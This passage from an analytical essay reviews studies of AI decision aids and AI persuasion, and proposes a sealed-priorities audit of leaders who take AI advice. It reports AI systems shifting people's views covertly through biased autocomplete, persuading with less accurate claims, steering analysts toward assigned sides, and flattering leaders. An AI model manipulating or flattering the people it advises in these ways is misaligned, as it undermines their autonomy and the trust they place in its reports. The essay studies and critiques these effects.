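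Patients in the AI group gave the decision process an average score of 68.9 out of 100, compared with 48.8 in the control group. The score comes from five questions about the consultation, such as whether the surgeon asked which treatment the patient preferred, so it depends on the surgeon as well as the AI. The surgeons also knew which patients had the report. The researchers did not measure knowledge or decisional conflict. In the AI group, 58 of 69 patients received the treatment they had chosen, compared with 44 of 60 in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

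Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, tested the same aid on 201 patients at the same medical school. The first four differences in the table are statistically significant and the last two are not.

| | AI decision aid | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| Decision process score | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Decisional Conflict Scale, ten-question version | 1.0 | 3.3 |
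| Decision Regret Scale after 6 to 9 months | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Had the treatment they wanted | 91% | 76% |
| Wanted a knee replacement | 24% | 19% |
| Had a knee replacement | 25% | 15% |

The result for conflict means little in practice, because both groups were far below the usual lower cut-off of 25. The result for concordance is more impressive, but concordance here was a direct match between the treatment patients wanted and the one they had. Patients in the AI group were also more confident about which treatment they preferred, so concordance may have improved partly because fewer of them were unsure.

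The researchers left out the knowledge part of the knee questionnaire because they thought its questions focused too much on surgery and a long test would burden patients who had all read the same material. But the AI group also received personal odds, and without a test nobody can tell whether those patients understood them. The model was trained on data from more than 700,000 people who had knee replacements, so it predicted the results of surgery but not of exercise and medicine. Patients therefore had to compare their own odds for surgery with general information about nonsurgical treatment.

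After the educational material and before they saw the predictions, patients in the AI group rated how much lasting pain relief they wanted, how ready they were to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they would accept. However, each scale ran from surgical to nonsurgical treatment, so rating a preference was close to choosing a treatment. The control group did not rate these preferences, and the researchers did not use the ratings to calculate concordance.

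The results for knee health are a reason for caution, because extra operations can't explain the difference between the groups. After six to nine months, the AI group averaged 69.5 out of 100 and the control group averaged 47.0. Only about 10 more patients in every 100 had surgery, so even if each gained 50 points, the group's average would rise by only 5. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients who used the aid were more engaged and followed their treatment plans better. The groups may also have received different care, since the surgeons were not blinded and one had helped develop the aid.

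### Chatbots that inform patients

The knee aid makes predictions but doesn't converse. Trials of chatbots are mostly newer and smaller. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* includes a pilot trial with people considering genetic testing for hereditary cancer. Decisional conflict averaged 33.4 in the chatbot group and 53.3 in the comparison group, and regret averaged 17.5 and 37.1, respectively. Knowledge scores rose by only 0.57 points in the chatbot group and 0.36 in the comparison group. Chatbot users apparently felt much less conflicted than the comparison group without having learned much more, although the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

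*Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation* describes a trial in which patients with problems such as incontinence used ChatGPT-4o before their first visit, after it or not at all. The trial mainly tests whether the chatbot affects decisional conflict. *Effectiveness of an Interactive Consulting System to Enhance Patients' Decision-making* (2023) is the registration of a trial that compares a chatbot built on large language models with decision aid booklets for cataract patients. This is a harder test than a comparison with usual care, because booklets already teach patients a good deal.

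Some researchers have focused on how patients feel. The ASCO Post reports on a 2026 trial in which a language model answered prostate cancer patients' questions before surgery. The researchers wanted to reduce anxiety and save doctors time, and an exploratory analysis suggested that the AI could reduce anxiety even without a doctor.

A few language model tools also help patients work out their values. *Patient-Centered RAG for Oncology Visit Aid* (Liu, An and Mihalcea, 2025) describes an interactive version of the Ottawa Personal Decision Guide for men with early prostate cancer. The tool looks up medical information, helps patients clarify what matters to them and drafts questions for the doctor. In a user study with patients and a clinical expert, it averaged 6.0 out of 7 for ease of use and 6.7 for the relevance of what it wrote. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making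 in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* describes a similar tool for young people with arthritis. Specialists found most of its answers acceptable for safety and for acknowledging what patients had said, but agreement on its treatment recommendations was low.

These ratings show that people can use the tools, but they do not establish that the values the tools record are accurate. Such a tool also makes it harder to record a patient's values before she receives advice, because the AI explains the options while it helps her decide what she cares about.

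Researchers can also test whether an AI's advice responds to the patient's values. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language models recommended treatment for invented patients. Each case included either a statement of the patient's values, for example that quality of life matters more than length of life, or a note that the patient had stated no preference. Each model rated the aggressiveness of its recommendation from 1 to 5 and reported whether the patient's values had influenced it. Comparing the ratings across statements is a better test than relying on the models' reports, because a model could report that the values influenced it and still recommend the same treatment to everyone.

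### Writing with a one-sided assistant

Experiments outside medicine show more directly that an AI can change what people say they think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had secretly set it up to argue for one side.

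Afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Opinions moved 0.22 standard deviations toward the view of the assistant that favored social media and 0.19 toward the view of the one that criticized it. These effects are small, but most people did not notice what caused them. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

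The researchers asked participants at the end what they had believed before the task. They did not ask beforehand, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. The assistant had shifted participants' recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. A patient's memory of what she used to care about is therefore a poor substitute for a record made at the time.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 2,582 people, again found that attitudes moved toward the AI's position and that most people were unaware of its bias. The topics included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Many people presumably have moral convictions about these topics.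 Neither warning participants about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift.

### Conversations designed to persuade

In larger experiments, researchers have told AIs to openly persuade people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. On average, the AI moved people 9.4 points toward the position it argued for, compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

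The AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructions to present facts and evidence worked best, and each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Moral reframing, presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average.

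This suggests the AI may have changed people's beliefs about the facts more than their basic values, so some of the shift may have been ordinary learning. Fact-checking in these experiments partly supports this, since 81% of the AI's claims were accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

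Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, which again suggests the advantage came from the quantity of information.

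The AI affected choices as well as opinions. In one experiment, participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the 2026 experiments, a follow-up five to ten months later found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

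Participants were also poor at noticing when the AI misled them. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

These experiments tested AIs that were instructed to persuade, but an ordinary AI adviser may have no such instructions. The participants were mostly paid volunteers discussing public policy, and people may hold firmer views about their own health or work.

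### Value judgments in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens without such instructions. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used another version of Claude to classify the conversations, so that nobody had to read users' messages without permission.

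The researchers looked for conversations in which an AI might distort someone's value judgments. The severe category covers users who systematically hand their moral judgment to the AI, for example by saying that they trust only its ethical guidance. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations were severe. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. When the researchers counted both moderate and severe cases, and included distorted beliefs and actions, they flagged about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software.

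In the flagged conversations about values, users nearly always asked for the AI's verdict and rarely disagreed with it. For example, they asked whether they had been wrong in an argument or a partner was manipulative, and the AI gave a confident answer instead of helping them work out what they thought.

The researchers found no case in which they could show that the AI had actually distorted someone's value judgment. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence that such distortion never happens. They didn't know what users had valued beforehand and could detect a distortion only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. They would therefore have missed anyone whom the AI had fully persuaded.

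User ratings would not have revealed the problem either. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Perhaps people like being told what to think about a painful situation, or perhaps the advice was good. The classifications can't show which, because they describe how people asked for and received advice, not whether it served their values. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings also fell within one level of a human's, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds because the scale has only four levels.

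### Several effects in one conversation

None of these studies shows whether a single conversation with an AI can raise someone's knowledge, lower their decisional conflict and change their stated values. The table shows which of these three outcomes each main study measured.

| | Knowledge afterwards | Decisional conflict | Fit between choice and stated preference | Views before and after the AI |
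|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayakumar and colleagues, 2021 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Jayakumar and colleagues, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jakesch and colleagues | No | No | No | After only |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

The genetic testing pilot measured both knowledge and conflict, but its trial results cover only those two and regret.

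The effects can probably still occur together, because they seem to share a cause. A fluent adviser with a lot of relevant information can teach people facts, make them feel ready to choose and move them toward its own position. The 2026 persuasion experiments come closest to showing this. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 points, and people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Nobody tested people's knowledge, so it is unknown whether the unrestricted AI actually left them better informed.

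A shift of this size could change which treatment the weighted sum favors for the woman with the bad knee. Surgery fits her values better if she gives pain relief more than 60 of her 100 points. Suppose she starts at 55, so exercise and medicine fit better, and an AI raises that by 13 points, about the immediate effect in the 2026 experiments. At 68 points, surgery totals 6.4 and exercise and medicine total 5.6. If she then has the operation, her choice matches her stated values, and she may well feel informed and free of conflict.

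Her weights might move much less than this, since people's priorities for their own bodies may be firmer than their opinions on public policy. But if they did move, and the change faded as it did in the participants' opinions, she would be back at about 57 points within a year. She would already have the new knee, even though exercise and medicine would again fit her values better.

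## Adapting the measures to leaders who take advice from AI

No published study appears to have applied the medical measures to political, military or company leaders who take advice from an AI. The closest work on military decision-makers, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares future US Army officers with members of the public as they identify targets with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. But it measures how much people rely on the help, and identifying a target has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's priorities. The test for leaders set out below is therefore an untested proposal. It has a precedent in political science, where researchers have spent almost three decades checking whether voters choose by their own priorities.

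### Correct voting

In *Voting Correctly*, Lau and Redlawsk (1997) proposed that citizens do their duty if they vote "correctly" most of the time. A correct vote is for the candidate the person would have chosen with full information. Like informed choice, this standard covers both knowledge and values, and it doesn't depend on how well the winner governs.

They measured it in two ways. In the laboratory, people voted in a mock presidential primary, then received complete information about two of the candidates and said whether they would keep their vote. About two-thirds voted correctly by this standard. The measure is easy to defend because the voters judge their own votes, but some may have stuck with a candidate because they had already chosen that candidate, even though they would have picked someone else with full information from the start.

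The other measure can be calculated from ordinary election surveys. In *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk (2008) scored each candidate from −1 to +1 on everything the voter had expressed a view about, including policies, party and personality. They multiplied each score by a weight from 0 to 1 for its importance to the voter, and added up the results. Suppose a voter gives health care a weight of 1 and crime a weight of 0.5. Candidate A scores +0.6 on health care and −0.8 on crime, and candidate B scores −0.2 and +0.4. A's total is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and B's is −0.2 + 0.2, or 0, so a vote for A counts as correct.

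Across nine elections from 1972 to 2004, an average of 75.1% of voters chose correctly, with a low of just under 51% in 1980 and a high of just over 85% in 2004. People who knew more about politics voted correctly more often, and so did people who saw large policy differences between the candidates, as we would expect if the measure tracks something real. But a voter who tossed a coin in a two-way race would be right half the time, so the 75% should be judged against a baseline of 50%.

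The calculation also has several weak points, most of which Lau and colleagues acknowledge:

- The surveys rarely asked how important each issue was, so the researchers inferred it from whether people were willing to answer questions about where the candidates stood. These weights hardly mattered. The totals correlated at 0.46 with how much people liked the candidates, compared with 0.45 when every issue counted equally.
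- Candidates often blur their positions. The researchers placed them by averaging the views of the better-informed half of the voters, who may have been misled too.
- Someone who votes for a second choice to keep out a third may be following their priorities exactly, but the calculation will usually count the vote as a mistake.
- In the laboratory, the two measures agreed in about 74% of cases. The share of people on whom they disagreed is therefore about as large as the share of voters who supposedly chose wrongly.

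For judging advice, the timing matters more than any of these, because the surveys recorded people's priorities after months of campaigning. A vote counts as correct even if a campaign persuaded the voter to care more about crime and then to vote for the candidate who is tough on it.

### How leaders differ from patients and voters

A minister who closes the schools has no comparison group, unlike patients in a trial or voters in an election, and a single decision reveals little about what influenced it. A recent American dispute is an example. In a letter to President Trump, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) cite reports that he spent hours talking to Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, in December 2025, and asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that many would likely celebrate. A few weeks later, Trump ordered the operation. The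 answer may have tipped the decision, supported one that Trump had already made, or had no effect. According to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), there is no evidence that the chatbot determined the decision.

A patient can decide by her own priorities, but a leader also has a duty to the people who gave them the office. If a minister privately cares most about reelection and closes the schools for that reason, the choice matches the minister's values but fails the public. Researchers would therefore need to record both the leader's own priorities and those set by the law, a manifesto or a company's board. A choice that conflicts with the second set is a matter for voters or shareholders even if the AI did not influence it.

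The source of the options also differs. Surgery and exercise were already the options before the woman with the bad knee saw anyone. A minister's AI adviser may come up with the options itself, and could offer three careful plans for closing schools and one weak plan for keeping them open.

Leaders also have reasons not to disclose the advice they get or their priorities. Trump has said that he uses AI but declined to explain how (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini during a political dispute, and opposition politicians attacked him for it. Another leader might reasonably conclude that silence is safer. Few ministers would want to say publicly that they would accept 100 deaths to save a month of schooling, although any decision about the schools implies some such figure. Many would say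 that both goals are paramount, and a researcher could not score that answer.

### A test with sealed priorities

A test for the minister would need an independent office, such as a national auditor, to run it. It could have five steps:

1. Before the minister consults the AI about the decision, the office records the minister's priorities as trade-offs, notes which option the minister favors so far, and seals the record.
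2. People with no stake in the choice list the options, estimate their effects and write a knowledge test.
3. The minister consults the AI, takes the knowledge test, states the priorities again and then decides. The office keeps the whole conversation with the AI.
4. The office scores the choice against both the sealed and the later priorities, and the minister gives a reason for every change between them.
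5. The office repeats this over many decisions and builds a model of how this minister weighs one thing against another.

The AI should not see the sealed record, because it could use it to make its advice seem to fit the minister's values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment in which people favored an AI adviser that reasoned from their preferred values but recommended an option those values did not favor. An AI that argues from the minister's values may therefore win trust for advice that doesn't suit the minister. The minister can still tell the AI their priorities in their own words, since it can hardly serve the minister without knowing them.

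Here is how the scoring might work, with invented figures. The minister is choosing between keeping the schools open and closing them for eight weeks. In the sealed record, the minister would give up three weeks of schooling to prevent 100 deaths. After talking to the AI, the minister would give up five weeks to prevent the same number. The independent experts estimate that closing the schools would prevent 200 deaths, and the AI estimates 300. Closure fits the minister's priorities if preventing the deaths is worth more to the minister than eight weeks of schooling.

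| | Experts' estimate (200 deaths prevented) | AI's estimate (300 deaths prevented) |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed priorities (3 weeks per 100 deaths) | Worth 6 weeks: keep open | Worth 9 weeks: close |
| Later priorities (5 weeks per 100 deaths) | Worth 10 weeks: close | Worth 15 weeks: close |

If the minister closes the schools, the choice fits three of the four combinations. The exception is the sealed priorities with the experts' estimate, the only combination the AI did not influence. Either the new priorities or the AI's estimate would have been enough by itself to make the choice fit. The office can check the AI's estimate against the evidence and ask the minister why 100 deaths now seem worth two more weeks of schooling. If the minister replies that a visit to a crowded hospital made the deaths more real, the AI probably had little to do with the change in priorities. If the minister repeats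 the AI's words, the office can look up what else the AI said and what it left out.

Such a test requires a record of the conversation. The Democrats argue in their letter that the law requires American presidents and their staff to preserve their questions to chatbots, and the answers, as presidential records. If so, some of the records needed for the test may already exist in the United States, but the sealed priorities would not.

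The model in the fifth step should be based on choices the minister made without the AI, so that the AI's advice doesn't influence the model. Few leaders have made enough comparable decisions, so the office could ask the minister to choose between options in several dozen short invented cases that vary the deaths, the weeks of schooling and the cost. A regression on these choices estimates how much weight the minister gives each factor, and the office then keeps those weights fixed.

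The AI can work through the same cases. *The Prompt War* (2025) used a similar method to study what leads AI models to favor military intervention. Public support at home and the chance of victory carried more weight than deaths, economic crisis or international condemnation. A defense minister who cares most about casualties would want to know that before asking such a model for advice. Comparing how much weight the minister and the AI give each factor also shows in advance where they are likely to disagree.

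### Why a score of 80% can mean complete obedience

Those disagreements provide nearly all the information. Suppose a leader makes 100 decisions, and the AI recommends the option that fits the leader's sealed priorities in 80 of them. A leader who always obeys the AI will match their own priorities 80% of the time. That is a higher rate than in the knee survey, where 73% of patients had treatment that matched their goals, even though this leader has handed every decision to the AI.

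On the 80 decisions where the AI and the leader's priorities agree, an obedient leader and an independent one do the same thing. Only the other 20 can tell them apart. If the leader chooses by their own priorities in a share *s* of those 20, and in all of the 80, then:

score = 80 + 20*s*

A score of 90% therefore means that the leader gave in to the AI in half of the disagreements. The problem gets worse when the leader and the AI agree more often. If they agree on 95 decisions out of 100, a leader who always obeys the AI scores 95%, and only the other five decisions can show who is in charge.

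Twenty decisions are also a small sample. If the leader follows their own priorities in 14 of them, the overall score is 94%, but the leader's underlying rate of independence could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%.

Mistakes in recording priorities distort the measure further, because they are concentrated among the apparent disagreements. Say the office works out the wrong option from the sealed record in 10% of cases, at random. It will identify 18 of the 20 real disagreements, but it will also count 8 of the 80 agreements as disagreements. In those 8 cases, a leader who never defers to the AI will still choose the option it recommended, and so will seem to have deferred in 8 of 26 apparent disagreements, or 31%. A 10% error rate is optimistic, given how much people's answers vary with the method and from month to month.

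### Advisers with opposed leanings

A better way to distinguish the two leaders is to control what the adviser recommends. For each decision, the office tosses a coin to choose between two versions of the AI, one that argues for the first option and one that argues for the second. A leader who follows their own priorities will choose the same option with either version, while an obedient leader will choose whichever option the AI argues for.

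The table compares this with the ordinary adviser who agrees with the leader on 80 decisions out of 100.

| | Ordinary adviser: fits own priorities | Opposed leanings: fits own priorities | Opposed leanings: follows the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows own priorities | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Gives in to half of the disagreements | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Always obeys the adviser | 80% | 50% | 100% |

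The coin makes the adviser disagree with the leader's priorities in about 50 decisions instead of 20. The last column is also the only one that doesn't require a record of anyone's priorities, so mistakes in that record can't distort it. With 20 decisions, an independent leader would follow the adviser in 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with fifty professional analysts. The analysts used an AI agent from Anthropic to work out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice program for its members. They had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favor. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know that anyone had assigned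 it a side.

They chose the agent's side 86% of the time, so they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored its rival. A leader this easy to sway would have about a 95% chance of following the adviser in at least 15 of 20 decisions, so the test could detect such a leader without hundreds of decisions.

The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of the agent's influence. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This is a good reason to check a minister's stated reasons against the minister's conversation with the AI. But an adviser can make a decision more competent while making it less the decision-maker's own. Serious flaws appeared in 6% of the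 analyses done with the agent, compared with 55% of those done without it.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken a position, so in many cases the analyst probably had no settled view for it to change. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% of them switched. An agent with no assigned side still chose the same five options in 91% of its runs. An ordinary AI adviser may therefore consistently favor certain options, and it could push the choices of a hundred officials who consult it in the same direction.

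The trial doesn't show that a minister would be as easily swayed. The data were artificial, the analysts were new to farming, and the choices were mostly technical. The coin's direct effect on the final recommendation was only 17 points and was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, the assigned sides together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Lasser (2026) calls the task low-stakes and fairly value-neutral in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, and suspects that people are easier to influence when less depends on the result.

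In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), however, people decided about a real donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI as more convincing and more trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. The advisers may have pushed in different directions, so their effects could have canceled out. A design with assigned leanings would reveal such effects. Either way, how convincing people find an adviser is a poor measure of whether it changed what they did.

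To make the results easier to interpret, the office should include decisions in which the sealed priorities clearly favor one side. When two options are nearly tied, either one fits the leader's priorities, and following the adviser does little harm. The office should use secretly slanted advisers with opposed leanings only in training exercises, not in a real epidemic, although leaders might take the exercises less seriously. For actual decisions, the minister could hear the best case for each option from two openly partisan AIs, with a coin toss deciding which speaks first. If the minister usually sides with the first speaker, the order of the advice is influencing decisions that should depend on the minister's priorities.

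### Objections

A leader who already knows what the AI will recommend could game the test by stating priorities to match. Leaders who talk to an AI every day may also have no clear moment "before the advice" when their priorities could be recorded. A minister's office could reduce both problems by recording priorities on a regular schedule, using invented cases that don't resemble the week's news. But the value of these records would depend on how honestly the minister answers, and a minister who fears a leak has good reason not to be honest. Where the law allows, it might help to publish the scores but keep the priorities sealed until the minister leaves office.

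Advisers can adapt as well. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser who knows that a decision-maker may also consult an AI and can predict what it will recommend. In the model, the decision-maker's final answer is an average of their own first guess and the recommendations, weighted by trust. Suppose the minister's first guess is to close the schools for four weeks, and all the weights are equal. Without the AI, an adviser who also wants four weeks can say so. But if the adviser expects the AI to recommend two, they will recommend six, because the average of four, two and six is four. Adding a rival adviser can thus make the first one less candid, and the minister may get exaggerated advice from both.

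The burden of keeping records is easier to reduce. If each record takes ten minutes, 100 decisions would take a minister nearly 17 hours. Recording only the 20 decisions on which the minister and the AI are most likely to differ would take a little over three hours, and the comparison of weights described above could identify them. The results would then describe only those 20 decisions, which are the ones that matter for this purpose.

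Vague priorities are a more serious difficulty. In the school example, the two options tie at four weeks of schooling per 100 deaths. If the minister says three weeks when answering one way and five when answering another, the sealed record favors neither option, and the office should report no result. A minister who is vague about everything would therefore never fail the test. The office could at least reveal this by publishing how many decisions it was unable to score, but readers could not tell from that number whether the minister was evasive or undecided. An undecided minister may be the easiest for an adviser to influence.

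A leader may also have a good reason to change their mind, and a test that punished this would encourage stubbornness. A mismatch with the sealed priorities should therefore lead to questions, but not count as a failure by itself. The office can use the same checks that help tell learning from steering in patients, but these rely heavily on judgment, and two honest auditors could disagree about the same change.

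Some experts would rely on accountability rather than on these measures. When a journalist asked how to tell whether a president who uses an AI is still in control, Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, replied that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use". She thinks that the more power people have, the more they need a network around them that holds them to account. This seems right, and a sealed record would do little good if no court, parliament or newspaper could act on it. But the people in that network also need information about how leaders use AI. A parliament could ask a minister much better questions if it knew that the minister had sided with the AI in 19 out of 20 disagreements, rather than only that the minister uses AI.

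### What a pass or a fail would prove

| Measure | What a pass would show | What a fail would show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent knowledge test | The leader knows the tested facts about the listed options | The leader lacks facts that bear on the choice, whether or not the adviser is to blame |
| Decisional Conflict Scale | The leader feels ready to decide | The leader needs help, or the choice is hard |
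| Fit with later priorities | The choice agrees with what the leader now says matters | Something else decided it, such as pressure from the party, or the record is wrong |
| Fit with sealed priorities | The choice didn't require a change in values | The leader's values changed or the leader acted against them, for good or bad reasons |
| Reasons for each change | The leader can point to something that others can check | The leader can't explain the change, which suggests deference |
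| Choices where leader and adviser differ | The leader is able to overrule the adviser | The adviser usually prevails, unless errors in the record explain the result |
| Advisers with opposed leanings | The adviser's side made little difference to these decisions | The adviser's side changed decisions that the leader's priorities should have settled |

The fit with later priorities is closest to what most medical trials measure, but it provides the least evidence about the adviser. The measure in the last row would provide the most direct evidence of influence, though only for the kinds of decisions in the exercise.

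A leader with a flattering AI adviser could pass almost all of these tests. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may give leaders back "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis." Suppose the minister has always believed that children hardly spread the disease, and the AI agrees. The minister keeps the schools open, feels no conflict and has no change of values to explain, and the choice matches the sealed priorities exactly. Assigning the AI a side wouldn't expose the problem either, because an AI that must argue for a given option is no longer free to flatter. Only the knowledge test could reveal the problem, and only if it included a question about how the disease spreads.
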